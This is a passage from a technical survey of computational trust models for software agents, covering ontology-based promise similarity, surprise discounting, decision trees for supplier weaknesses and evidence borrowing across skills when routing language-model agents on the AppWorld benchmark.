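$$\text{Sim}=\prod_{k=1}^{5}\text{Sim}_k^{\,\gamma_k}$$

An exponent $\gamma_k$ of 0 removes an element from the comparison, and a larger exponent gives it more weight, as the coefficients did for the relief shipments. The ontology supplies the distances between words, but someone still has to decide how much a change of role matters compared with a change of goods, and Osman and colleagues leave that decision open.

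### Capability

The model estimates the chance that a peer keeps a promise by multiplying the probability that the peer can do what it promised by the probability that it does so, given that it promised.

$$P(\text{kept})=P(\text{can})\times P(\text{does}\mid\text{promised})$$

To calculate a peer's capability, the truster lists every constraint the peer has met. It then finds the closest match on this list for each constraint in the new job and takes the lowest match score as the capability. If a job has three constraints with best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, capability is 0.7. *Good Enough Answer Algorithms* (Giunchiglia, Sierra and colleagues, 2007) presents an earlier version of the model that multiplies the matches instead, which gives 0.50.

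This calculation ignores failures, so a peer that has met a constraint once and failed at it 99 times has a capability of 1. This is defensible if "can" is taken literally, since one success proves that the peer was able to meet the constraint. However, a carrier that has since sold its lorries keeps its full capability because nothing removes an entry from the list, even though Osman and colleagues describe agents' capabilities as "dynamic and continuously evolving". The calculation can also underrate newcomers, because a peer that fails its first job has an empty list and therefore a capability of zero.

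Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if capability and willingness are independent. Osman and colleagues argue that they are, because a fraud will promise things it cannot do and a capable agent may not bother. Both cases occur, but they don't establish independence. Suppose the truster thinks a peer is equally likely to be a skilled professional, both able and willing, or an impostor who is neither. Each probability is 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the chance of success is 0.5. Osman and colleagues also say that a sincere agent would not promise what it knows it cannot do. If so, a sincere agent's promise is evidence of its ability, which the model does not use.

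Willingness and capability are also hard to tell apart because a truster cannot observe willingness, so the model estimates it from what arrived. A broken sensor that reports faithfully therefore looks unwilling, and if it also matches poorly on capability, the truster marks it down twice for one fault. Separating the two would be more useful if the record included the reason each promise failed.

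### Willingness and the discounting of surprises

To update willingness, the truster goes through its past experiences with the peer. Each one counts according to how similar the old promise is to the new one, with a correction for how far the peer strayed from its word:

$$S=\bigl(1-|\text{Sim}(\text{old result},\text{old promise})-\text{Sim}(\text{new result},\text{new promise})|\bigr)\times\text{Sim}(\text{new promise},\text{old promise})$$

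The truster reasons by analogy. In the paper's example, a police agent once promised to find a safe place for residents and found one for students. It now promises a safe place for cattle, and the truster estimates the chance that the agent will find one for goats. If goats are as close to cattle as students are to residents, the two deviations are equal, and the old experience counts at the full similarity between the two promises. With an invented similarity of 0.4 between promises, $S$ is then 0.4. If the deviations differ by 0.2, $S$ falls to 0.32.

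The model does not simply move the estimate towards the new outcome by the fraction $S$. It first discounts outcomes that differ from what the truster expected. In a simplified version, with a single trust value $t$ and an outcome that the truster scores as $d$, the whole update is

$$t_{\text{new}}=t+S\,(1-|d-t|)\,(d-t)$$

The middle factor is the caution rule. Osman and colleagues justify it by arguing that a result very different from past trust is "perhaps a mistake", while a slight deviation may be the start of a trend.

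If a peer with a trust of 0.9 fails completely in a dealing with $S=0.7$, the surprise is 0.9 and the middle factor is 0.1. Trust then falls by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063, to about 0.84. Without the caution rule, it would fall to 0.27. The table gives the result for other outcomes.

| Score of the new outcome | Trust afterwards, with the rule | Trust afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
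| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Under the rule, a peer loses more trust for a slightly disappointing delivery than for no delivery at all. If a peer intends to cheat a truster that uses this rule, it should therefore deliver nothing.

Discounting surprises makes sense when the record is unreliable. A message can get lost, a user can click the wrong rating, and a sensor can give a false reading. If a truster has seen hundreds of good results from a peer and knows that some percentage of its records are wrong, one terrible result is quite likely to be an error. But the rule depends only on the level of trust, not on how much evidence supports it. A trust of 0.9 gets the same protection whether it comes from a thousand dealings or from a high default. The beta formula also reacts slowly to one failure after a long record, but it does so because of the amount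 of evidence in that record.

The protection also grows with trust. Ignoring decay, a peer at 0.9 falls below 0.5 only after four complete failures with $S=0.7$, and a peer at 0.99 only after nine. At exactly 1, a complete failure has no effect. The rule is just as slow to restore trust in reformed peers, since a perfect delivery raises trust from 0.1 only to 0.16. A safer version would discount an isolated surprise, then count it in full once a similar one occurs. There's little reason to discount outcomes that the truster can check reliably.

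Outcomes reported by other agents can enter the same update, although Osman and colleagues leave the reliability of such gossip to other methods.

### Decay and the final score

Old information fades towards a default distribution $D$:

$$P_{\text{new}}=\nu P+(1-\nu)D$$

The published value of $\nu$ is 0.95. With a default of 0.5, a trust value of 0.9 would drop to 0.74 after ten rounds of decay and 0.64 after twenty. In the sample algorithm, a round happens only when the truster processes a relevant experience, so a peer that does nothing for a year keeps the same trust value.

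When the probability of one outcome changes, the model adjusts the others to keep the new distribution as close as possible to the old one, using relative entropy, a measure from information theory. If a seller's probabilities are 0.6 for wine, 0.3 for whisky and 0.1 for nothing, and new evidence raises wine to 0.7, whisky and nothing shrink proportionally, to 0.225 and 0.075.

Osman and colleagues offer three ways for the truster to turn this distribution into a trust score. The *ideal* score is 1 minus the relative entropy between the best results the truster could reasonably hope for and the results it expects. The *preferred* score multiplies each outcome's probability by how much the truster likes that outcome and sums the products. The *certainty* score is based only on acceptable outcomes and is high when one of them is much more likely than the others.

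The choice among them can reverse a ranking. Suppose the truster values wine at 1, whisky at 0.5 and no delivery at 0, accepts either drink, and considers certain delivery of wine ideal. Seller A has the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from above. Seller B sends wine with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends nothing.

| Score | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.49 | −1.30 |
| Preferred | 0.75 | 0.10 |
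| Certainty | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Seller B gets a perfect certainty score because the formula rescales the acceptable outcomes to add up to 1, which removes the seller's 90% failure rate from the calculation. A truster can use that score to predict what it will get if the deal goes well, but not whether the deal will go well. The ideal score can drop below zero without limit. Of the three, only the preferred score behaves like the trust values in the earlier sections, and the sample algorithm uses it.

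### Defaults that transfer nothing

By default, the sample algorithm sets both $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ to 1 and the threshold to 0.8. The truster ignores past promises whose similarity to the present one is below the threshold. Osman and colleagues do not work out what these settings imply, so the figures below come from putting numbers into their formula.

Two different terms are at least one link apart, so with $\kappa_1=1$ their similarity is at most $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, however deep they are in the ontology. This is always below the willingness threshold of 0.8. A good record in beer therefore has no effect on expected willingness to deliver wine, even though the model was supposed to provide this transfer. Capability has no threshold, but the similarity of a near match is still at most 0.37.

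Better values appear in the 2007 report, where Giunchiglia and colleagues cite about 0.2 for $\kappa_1$ and 0.6 for $\kappa_2$ as a good model of human intuitions about similarity, though their own algorithm also defaults to 1 for both.

| Pair of terms | Links | Depth | Similarity with 1 and 1 | Similarity with 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, male | 1 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Male, female | 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
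| Boy, girl | 4 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.37 |
| Boy, teacher | 6 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The last column looks much more sensible, but nothing in it reaches 0.8. With these values, two terms pass the threshold only if one is the direct parent of the other and the parent is at least four levels down. Two terms under the same parent, as beer and wine would be in most ontologies, reach 0.67 at best. A truster that wants to learn about wine from beer has to lower the threshold as well, to about 0.6, and to below 0.37 to include boy and girl. Osman and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for agents that rarely interact with others.

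Multiplying the similarities of the five elements makes a high threshold even stricter. If every exponent is 1 and every element has a similarity of 0.95, the whole promise has a similarity of 0.77 and the truster ignores it.

Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using separate thresholds, 0.8 for the outcomes that the truster would consider possible and only 0.1 for past promises to count as relevant. If only the wording of the promise is considered, terms up to two links apart would have had some influence, even with $\kappa_1=\kappa_2=1$. They also set the similarity of a term to itself to 1. The 2013 formula doesn't do this, and with $\kappa_2=1$ a term one level below the top has a similarity of only 0.76 to itself, which is too low to pass the threshold.

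The algorithm spreads the initial probability evenly over all outcomes that are similar enough to the promise. Under the default settings, the promised outcome is normally the only one, so its probability is 1 before there is any evidence. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, no later evidence can lower it. Read literally, the algorithm trusts every peer completely and permanently. Looser settings bring in more outcomes, but then the default trust depends on how many close neighbours the promise has in the vocabulary. With the algorithm's standard preferences, which value only the exact thing promised, a promise with four close neighbours starts at 0.2 and a promise with one starts at 0.5. A practical version needs at least one catch-all outcome for everything other than what the peer promised, and a deliberately chosen starting value. Osman and colleagues note that a generous starting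 value would encourage whitewashing.

### Scores that peers give themselves

A past record cannot show whether a peer fits the exact technical specification of a new job, so the model also has each peer compare a role's constraints with its own abilities before signing up. The peer writes both as trees, with a function such as "measurement" at the root and items such as the date and the water level as branches. It then calculates the edit distance between the trees, which measures the changes needed to turn one into the other. To get the *matching score*, it divides this distance by the size of the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect fit scores 1.

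Only the peer can check the score, because it depends on the peer's private data. Even an honest peer may get it wrong if its vocabulary is badly organised. Giunchiglia and colleagues still consider the score useful, partly because the truster's judgement can miss relevant differences. Two constraints may look almost identical in the truster's ontology even though the peer uses quite different abilities to meet them, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

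The truster can combine the two scores by discarding peers with a low matching score and taking a weighted average of trust and matching for the rest. Alternatively, it can sort peers into bands by matching score and pick the most trusted peer in the highest band, moving down a band if no peer there is trusted enough.

A peer that overstates its matching score can keep benefiting from the lie if it performs well enough. Osman and colleagues claim that lying cannot help in the long run, because such a peer will perform badly and lose trust. But with equal weights, an honest peer with a matching score of 0.6 and a trust of 0.9 gets 0.75, and a liar that declares a perfect match gets the same total with a trust of only 0.5. A peer that succeeds slightly more than half the time can thus keep beating one that succeeds nine times in ten by declaring a 1 every time. The banded method is even easier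 to exploit, because a false 1 puts the liar in the top band, where it needs only enough trust to pass the minimum. A truster could counter this by recording how far each peer's declared scores exceed its results and correcting later declarations accordingly.

### The flood experiment

In 2008, Osman and colleagues tested the model in a simulated flood. A civil protection unit needed water-level readings from six locations, each with 20 sensor agents. Some sensors were accurate and matched the request perfectly, some were accurate but matched it imperfectly, some were damaged, and some reported in an unexpected format, such as inches instead of metres. At each of 50 time steps, the unit chose one sensor per location. Each configuration ran 15 times.

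The unit chose sensors at random, by highest trust, or by the average of trust and matching score. Any wrong reading, however far off, counted as an error of 0.5, and a right one counted as 0. Random choice had an average error of about 0.5 throughout, which means that nearly every sensor it chose was wrong.

When each location had at least one accurate sensor with a perfect match, trust did clearly better than random choice, and the combined strategy found the right sensors even faster. In another configuration, the accurate sensors had imperfect matches and the damaged ones had perfect matches. The combined strategy began badly there because it tried the damaged sensors first, but it recovered within a few time steps and ended up ahead of trust alone. Osman and colleagues take this as evidence that the method would cope with peers that lie about their match. But a damaged sensor is easy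 to detect, because it never gives a right answer and so quickly loses trust. The experiment did not include any peer that lied about its match and performed passably.

The experiment also didn't test transfer between different tasks. The unit made the same request of the same kind of agent at every step, and each sensor was consistently right or consistently wrong. A truster could therefore find an accurate sensor just by crossing off each one that failed. With one accurate sensor among 20, this would take ten or eleven tries on average and 20 at most. Osman and colleagues report much the same limit for their own strategies. With 4, 10, 20 or 40 agents per location, the error reached zero in no more steps than there were agents. The experiment is good evidence that remembering past failures helps, but it gives no evidence about the effect of comparing promises by their meaning.

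The calculations were also slow. In timings from a slightly different experiment, an interaction with a randomly chosen sensor took about 25 seconds at every step. By the final steps, the trust strategy added almost 30 seconds and the combined strategy added 40, because the program reprocessed the entire history at each step. Storing intermediate results would avoid most of this repetition. Osman and colleagues also mention using the model to choose suppliers, but give no measurements from that work.

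### Trust in advice

A later model from the same institute applies the approach to advice. Osman, Gutierrez and Sierra, in *Trustworthy Advice* (2014), treat a piece of advice as a plan together with a goal that the plan should achieve, as when a music teacher tells a pupil to practise scales every day in order to play the piano well. For the advice to work as intended, the pupil has to agree to the plan (*compliance*), carry it out (*honour*), and reach the goal by doing so (*goal realisation*). The probability of success along this route is the product of the three:

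$$P(\text{advice works})=P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{advised})\times P(\text{performs}\mid\text{agreed})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{performed})$$

If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the advice works about half the time. Multiplying them is better justified than multiplying capability by willingness, because each probability is conditional on the step before it. It still assumes that what pupils do depends on what they agreed to and not on what the teacher originally advised, and that whether they reach the goal depends only on what they did. Osman and colleagues admit that the first assumption can fail. A pupil told to practise three times a week might agree to two but later try for three.

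On this account, a good adviser knows both the subject and the person they advise. For example, if a pupil always does half of what he agrees to, his teacher can ask for twice as much.

The three factors use past experience differently. For compliance, the truster looks at how the same person responded to similar plans and goals from similar advisers. For goal realisation, it pools everyone's experience, on the assumption that a plan has the same effect whoever carries it out. For honour, the model replaces similarity with a one-way measure called *empowerment*. Someone who can drive a truck can also drive a car, but the reverse doesn't follow. In the paper's music example, full ability to practise the piano implies an ability of 0.9 to practise scales and 0.5 to practise band improvisation. (The paper's pseudo-code has the direction the wrong way round compared with its equation, which would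 let car driving count in full towards truck driving.)

The new model also drops the caution rule. Each experience raises the probability of the outcome that occurred by a small share of the distance to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon R$$

$R$ is the relevance of the experience and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the step. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and full relevance, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.64. For someone who has kept 90% of their agreements, one broken agreement raises the estimated probability of breaking the next from 0.10 to 0.19. An unexpected event now moves the estimate more than an expected one, but the cap still limits the effect of any single experience. Capping the step is a better guard against freak results than ignoring whatever looks surprising. Osman and colleagues' implementation also starts with a single outcome called "unknown" and adds real outcomes as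 they occur, which supplies the catch-all that the earlier algorithm lacked.

The experiments simulated music pupils with ten plans, ten goals and 5 to 30 advisers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the model with random choice and with a reduced form of EigenTrust, a well-known reputation algorithm, that ranked advisers only by the pupil's own past results. With 30 mediocre or incompetent advisers, the new model reached high success rates while EigenTrust's remained low. With five advisers ranging from competent to incompetent, both did well, and the new model settled sooner. In these runs, however, the pupil had one fixed goal and the new model could rate each plan separately, so it could pick out the good plans that even bad advisers occasionally recommend.

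Another experiment dealt more directly with context. A pupil had five goals that changed at random, and each adviser was an expert on one goal and ignorant about the others. Rating each piece of advice gave the fastest start, but rating each adviser separately for each goal gave the highest success in the end. Rating advisers in general did not work, which Osman and colleagues attribute to overgeneralising.

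That result supports keeping goals separate. It is a much weaker test of using evidence from one goal to judge another, because the advisers' skills did not carry over between goals and no version of the model ran with similarity switched off. The ontology was also so small that most of its terms were far apart.

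## Learning which contexts matter and how much evidence to borrow

The coefficients for relief shipments and the path lengths in an ontology are set before the first delivery and never updated, so a longer record doesn't correct them if they are wrong. Urbano and colleagues add that a designer has to decide how similar two situations are before knowing which situations will come up. They think that fixed measures suit settings with plenty of evidence and stable contexts, and that an open market offers neither.

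A truster can also learn from recorded outcomes which contexts are similar, though. If carriers that do well with food also tend to do well with medical supplies, the two cargoes are similar for the purpose of trust, regardless of their positions in a vocabulary.

### Retrieving the nearest cases

*Case-based reasoning* is an artificial intelligence method that handles a new problem by looking up the most similar old ones. Tavakolifard and colleagues applied it to trust in their Context Management Framework, which Urbano and colleagues review. The truster stores past situations, and when it meets an unfamiliar one, it retrieves the closest cases and infers trust from them. Their example is Bob, a good car mechanic. He is probably quite good at repairing motorcycles too, but his skill with cars doesn't suggest that he can do heart surgery.

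To find the closest cases, the framework describes situations in an ontology and applies SimRank, an algorithm that rates two things as similar if similar things link to them, so the designer doesn't have to enter a similarity score for every pair. But the links come from the ontology, not from outcomes, so car and motorcycle repair would keep the same score even if every good car mechanic turned out to be bad at repairing motorcycles. Urbano and colleagues also think SimRank makes weak assumptions about how different objects resemble each other, which keeps the framework from scaling to more complex descriptions.

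Retrieval limits the influence of remote evidence. A hundred good beer sales at a weight of 0.2 raised trust in a seller for fish to 0.955 under the beta formula. A truster that retrieves only the three closest cases would count three of those sales and arrive at 0.62. If the seller has also made three shellfish sales, with an invented weight of 0.8, and two went wrong, the truster retrieves those instead. Trust for fish is then 0.41, compared with 0.89 if the beer sales are included. But using a fixed number of cases discards good evidence too, because a truster with a hundred fish sales on record would still use only three.

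*A Trust Case-Based Model Applied to Agents Collaboration* combines a peer's rating from similar past collaborations with its general rating. A high general rating can therefore obscure poor performance in similar collaborations. With equal weights, a peer rated 0.3 in similar collaborations and 0.9 overall gets a combined rating of 0.6.

*A Case-Based Reasoning Framework to Choose Trust Models for Different E-Marketplace Environments*, by Irissappane and Zhang, uses the method to choose the trust model itself. In a real market, nobody knows for certain which buyers and sellers are honest, so nobody can directly check which model works best. Irissappane and Zhang build a store of simulated markets and assume that a model that does well in one market will do well in a similar one.

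### Splitting roles by performance

Hermoso, Centeno and colleagues (2008), in *Extending Virtual Organizations to improve trust mechanisms*, let outcomes change the categories. Their setting is an organisation of software agents with defined roles, such as patient and physician. For each peer, role and type of interaction, the truster stores a confidence value $c$, which is a moving average of past scores. Trust in a new situation is a weighted average of the values stored for that peer:

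$$\text{trust}=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\text{reliability}_j\times\text{similarity}_j$$

Reliability depends on how many outcomes went into the value and how much they varied. Similarity is a weighted sum of role similarity and interaction similarity. Each is 1 minus the ratio of the number of steps between the two terms in a hierarchy to the length of the longest possible path.

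Unlike the earlier fixed measures, this one changes as the system adds new roles. At intervals, the system takes each role and interaction, plots the agents by confidence and reliability, and divides them into groups using a standard algorithm, *k-means clustering*. A group becomes a new role if it has enough members and its average confidence and average reliability both exceed 0.5. In the paper's example, one group of physicians does well at heart operations and another at treating low self-esteem, so the system adds "surgeon" and "psychiatrist" below "physician". A patient who needs a heart operation then considers only surgeons.

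Splitting the "physician" role changes how much evidence from one treatment counts toward the other. Suppose role and interaction have equal weight, and the two treatments are as far apart as the hierarchy allows. Before the split, a record in one treatment has a similarity of 0.5 to the other, only because the role is the same. If the new roles are two steps apart and the longest path is four steps, the similarity falls to 0.25.

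In a 2008 simulation, 20 customers made 15,000 requests for travel services from 20 providers, and the system looked for new roles after every 500 interactions. Customers did best with the learned roles, especially in the early rounds. However, the system had learned those roles in an earlier run of the same scenario, so these customers started with information that the others lacked. Hermoso and colleagues report the results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

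Their method also creates roles only for groups that perform well. It cannot record that some peers are good at everything except one thing, which is the pattern in the textile market.

### A decision tree for each supplier

Urbano and colleagues look for such weaknesses by building a *decision tree*, a set of nested yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, from each supplier's record. The tree belongs to one supplier, so a feature can matter a great deal for one and not at all for another. Their paper includes the record of a supplier with seven contracts:

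| Fabric | Quantity | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voile | Low | Medium | Success |
| Chiffon | Low | Short | Success |
| Chiffon | High | Medium | Failure |
| Voile | Medium | Medium | Success |
| Cotton | Low | Short | Success |
| Cotton | Medium | Long | Success |
| Voile | Low | Short | Success |

The algorithm has to decide which feature to ask about first. It uses *entropy*, which measures how mixed a set of outcomes is. Entropy is 0 if all outcomes are the same and 1 if half are successes and half failures. The *information gain* of a feature $A$ is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, when the algorithm divides the record $S$ by that feature:

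$$\text{Gain}(S,A)=\text{Entropy}(S)-\sum_v\frac{|S_v|}{|S|}\,\text{Entropy}(S_v)$$

$S_v$ is the part of the record in which the feature has the value $v$. The whole record has one failure in seven contracts, so its entropy is 0.59. Dividing by fabric leaves one success and one failure for chiffon, for a gain of 0.31. Dividing by deadline leaves one failure among three medium-deadline contracts, for a gain of 0.20. Dividing by quantity separates the failure from all the successes, for a gain of the full 0.59. The tree therefore splits on quantity, and the algorithm extracts one "failure tendency", which is high quantity with any fabric and deadline.

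If parts of a record are still mixed after the first division, the algorithm divides them again. In the simulations, one supplier's tree showed failures with voile in general, but with cotton only when the deadline was short. A distance that adds up one term per feature cannot represent this, because it gives the deadline the same importance for every fabric.

The buyer then computes

$$\text{trust in the situation}=\text{general trust}\times\text{adequacy}$$

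where adequacy is 0 if the order matches a failure tendency and 1 otherwise. A supplier with a general trust of 0.8 keeps it for small orders and drops to 0 for large ones. The buyer can still choose it if there is nobody better.

Zero is a harsh estimate after a single failed order in a category. The beta formula would give 0.33. With either estimate, a buyer that gives strangers 0.5 would prefer to try someone new.

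A short record can also produce the wrong rule. Urbano and colleagues applied their method to the supplier that kept receiving short-deadline work it could not do. Its first three contracts were two successes and a failure, and the failed one differed from the others in fabric, quantity and deadline. All three features therefore had the same information gain, and the algorithm picked fabric, producing the rule that the supplier fails with cotton. After six contracts, the algorithm correctly predicted failure on short deadlines, but because of one unlucky failure it also predicted failure on medium ones. Buyers who followed this tree would have avoided the four remaining short-deadline contracts, all of which failed, but would also have turned down medium-deadline offers that the supplier would nearly always have fulfilled.

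Wrong rules can be slow to disappear because they stop buyers from collecting the evidence against them. The cotton rule disappeared after a successful cotton delivery, which happened only because the buyers in that run were using reference contexts. Buyers who believed the rule would have had little reason to order cotton from this supplier.

### Results in the textile market

The 2011 experiment ran each model 15 times. The table shows the share of contracts that succeeded.

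| Suppliers | Context ignored | Reference contexts | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one weakness | 84.0% | 86.0% | 90.6% |
| A third are erratic | 81.1% | 80.7% | 87.4% |
| Weakness may change halfway | 80.8% | 81.7% | 86.9% |

The trees beat the better alternative in each row by 5 to 6 percentage points, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.3 points. No model could do much better than 95% in the first market, because every supplier failed 5% of the time even at work that suited it. After the early rounds, buyers using trees came close to that limit.

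They also tried more suppliers per round than the other buyers. General trust favours suppliers that buyers have already used, so a buyer tends to return to the same few. Setting a supplier's trust to zero for one kind of order makes the buyer more likely to try an untested one. Some of the gain probably comes from this extra exploration rather than from more accurate estimates.

The simulation suited the trees in several ways. Each buyer wanted the same thing in every round, and each contract had only three features with three values each. Information gain tends to favour features with many values, such as an order number, which would separate any record perfectly, but the simulation had no such features. Most important, suppliers were 19 times as likely to fail at unsuitable work as at other work, so one failure was strong evidence that the work was unsuitable. If the failure rates were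 60% and 20% instead, the ratio would be 3, and many rules drawn from a single failure would be wrong.

### One trust value per skill

A decision tree needs failures to learn from, and an agent that has barely attempted a task has few or none. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) study how much a truster should then rely on the agent's record in other skills. They consider language-model agents on an open platform, where a router sends each task to the agent it trusts most for the required skill. For example, an agent with a good record in Venmo, a payment app, is probably reliable in Splitwise, a bill-sharing app, even if it has hardly used Splitwise.

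Let $n_j$ be the number of outcomes on an agent's record in skill $j$, and $\bar x_j$ their average score. The estimate for skill $k$ pools the agent's records in all skills:

$$\text{trust}(k)=\frac{\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j\,\bar x_j}{\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j}$$

$w_{kj}$ is the weight of an outcome in skill $j$ for a decision about skill $k$, and it is 1 when the two are the same. This is a weighted average like the one for reference contexts, with a table of skills in place of a space of features. Xia and Wang compare four ways to fill in the table:

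- *No borrowing* sets all weights between different skills to 0, so each skill has its own record.
- *Full pooling* sets all weights to 1 and gives each agent a single overall score.
- *Fixed borrowing* uses a weight $\beta$, the *borrowing strength*, between skills that the designer has placed in the same group, and 0 between groups.
- *Correlation-based borrowing* sets the weight to $\beta$ times the correlation between the two skills, or to 0 if the correlation is negative.

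The correlation is computed across agents, and it is high if agents that score above average in one skill also score above average in the other. The similarity therefore comes from outcomes and doesn't require a description of the skills.

Suppose an agent has failed once at the target skill and succeeded ten times at a related one. With $\beta=0.1$, the ten successes count as one, and the estimate is

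$$\frac{1\times 1\times 0+0.1\times 10\times 1}{1\times 1+0.1\times 10}=\frac{1}{2}=0.5$$

The estimate would be 0 without borrowing and 10/11, or 0.91, with full pooling. If the correlation between the skills is 0.8, correlation-based borrowing gives each related outcome a weight of 0.08, and the estimate is 0.44.

The formula has no base rate, so $\beta$ cancels from the fraction when an agent has no outcomes in the target skill. The agent then gets exactly its score in the related skill, however small $\beta$ is. The same cancellation gave a carrier of durable goods full trust for medical supplies, and attackers can exploit it.

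### Bias, variance and the right amount to borrow

Xia and Wang describe $\beta$ as a control that trades variance for bias, as the choice between narrow and broad contexts does. A formula shows how much of each the truster gets. Let the agent succeed with probability $p$ at the target skill and $q$ at the related skill, with $n$ outcomes in the first and $m$ in the second. The related record then makes up a share $\lambda=\beta m/(n+\beta m)$ of the estimate, and the expected squared error is

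$$\lambda^2(q-p)^2+(1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\lambda^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m}$$

The first term is the squared bias, and the other two are variance. For an agent with $p=0.6$ and 20 related outcomes, the table gives the square root of the total, which is the typical size of the error.

| Target outcomes | Success rate at related skill | No borrowing | $\beta=0.1$ | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
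| 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Borrowed evidence, even if quite misleading, is better than none when there are only two target outcomes. When there are fifty, light borrowing makes almost no difference and full pooling does harm.

The value of $\beta$ that makes the expected squared error smallest is

$$\beta^*=\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)+m\,(q-p)^2}$$

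For the agent in the table, this weight is 0.59 when the related success rate is 0.7 and 0.13 when it is 0.9. It does not depend on $n$, because the share $\lambda$ already falls as direct evidence accumulates. It does depend on $m$, with each related outcome counting for less as the related record grows. The total borrowed, $\beta^* m$, can never exceed $p(1-p)/(q-p)^2$, whereas under a fixed weight it grows without limit as $m$ increases. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$, the limit is 2.7 outcomes, however long the related record is.

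A truster does not know $p$ and $q$, but it can estimate the typical gap between two skills from agents that have long records in both. Xia and Wang trace their estimator to *empirical Bayes*, a family of statistical methods that works this way.

The limit also corrects the ranking of the two bidders for the audit of a 10-million-dollar contract. A weight of 0.2 for each debugging task put the agent with 500 debugging tasks ahead of the agent with 30 expert-reviewed audits. Suppose success rates in debugging and auditing typically differ by 0.2, and audits succeed about 85% of the time. The 500 debugging tasks together should then count as about three audits. Under the beta formula, the debugging agent's trust is 0.76 and the auditor's is 0.83, so the auditor ranks higher even though debugging still counts as evidence.

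For a router, ranking agents correctly matters more than estimating exact probabilities. Borrowing evidence from an easy skill can change the ranking because it raises some agents' estimates more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds 40% of the time with a phone app and 90% with a note-taking app, while agent B succeeds 50% and 95% of the time. Both have 20 outcomes with the note-taking app, but with the phone app A has only 2 and B has 20. With $\beta=0.1$, and records that match these rates, the phone app estimates are 0.65 for A and 0.54 for B. The router picks A, although B is better with both apps. High correlation between the skills does not prevent this, because correlation ignores differences in average difficulty. Borrowing each agent's difference from the average for a skill, instead of its raw score, would fix the problem.

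### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang score a router by its *routing regret*, which is the average amount of skill lost by not choosing the best agent:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\theta_{\text{best},k}-\theta_{\text{chosen},k}\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the number of skills and $\theta$ is an agent's true success rate. If the best agents for two skills have rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and the router picks agents with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, regret is 0.15.

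One simulation used 12 agents with four skills in two groups, and ran 500 trials for each setting. When agents differed greatly and each had only one outcome per skill, fixed borrowing had a regret of 0.107, compared with 0.176 for no borrowing. The two methods' regrets converged as outcomes accumulated. When agents were similar, a single overall score was good enough.

When the skills were unrelated, fixed borrowing did worse than the alternative by 0.018. Correlation-based borrowing never did worse, because its weights shrink towards zero for unrelated skills. They don't reach zero because, with only 12 agents, the measured correlation between two unrelated skills has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the formula keeps positive errors but cuts off negative ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the remaining weights are too small to matter much.

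In another test with sparse evidence, regret fell from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109 at $\beta=0.1$, and stronger borrowing reduced it very little further. Xia and Wang therefore adopt 0.1. The small effect of stronger borrowing may reflect the test's set-up more than any general property of 0.1. If each agent has one pass-or-fail outcome in each of two related skills, the estimates rank the agents in the same order for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Agents that passed both tasks come first, then those that passed only the target task, then those that passed only the related one. Borrowing only breaks ties between agents with the same result on the target task, so any $\beta$ in this range works equally well. The amount of borrowing matters again when agents have records of very different lengths.

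Keeping a separate record for each skill improves on a single score when different agents are best at different skills, which is less likely if the skills are highly correlated. Borrowing evidence from other skills, by contrast, improves on separate records when the skills are correlated and the records are short. The simulation allowed both gains because skills were related within each group, but an agent could be good at one group and bad at the other.

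### Fourteen agents on AppWorld

To see whether real agents differ enough for this to matter, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps and a program checks the result. The data cover 14 agents, each combining a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that organises the model's steps. Each agent attempted the same 168 tasks, for a total of 2,352 episodes. The seven skills are the main apps in the tasks, such as Venmo, Spotify and the phone. The best agent varied by skill. GPT-4 Turbo with one scaffold was best on the phone, while GPT-4o was best on Venmo with another scaffold and on Spotify with a third.

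| Choice of agent | Average score | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The last row is an upper bound that no real router could reach, because it assumes knowledge of the results. Its 79.8% is the share of tasks that at least one of the 14 agents solved.

Choosing by skill added 0.041 to the average score, but only 0.010 on a harder set of 380 tasks. When Xia and Wang divided the original tasks into three levels of difficulty, the gain within each level was between 0.059 and 0.089. They attribute this pattern to correlation, which was 0.82 in the harder set, 0.79 in the original set, and 0.56 to 0.68 within the levels.

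These gains are probably too high, because Xia and Wang picked the best agents and scored them on the same episodes. Calculated this way, the gain can never be negative, as the best agent for a skill cannot score below the best overall agent on the results that made it the best. Luck alone can produce a gain of this size. If the three strongest agents were equally good at everything, each solving about half the tasks, picking a winner for each skill from 24 tasks would appear to solve about 5 percentage points more tasks than picking one overall winner. The reported gain in solved tasks is 5.4 points. (The effect of luck is smaller if the agents tend to fail the same tasks.)

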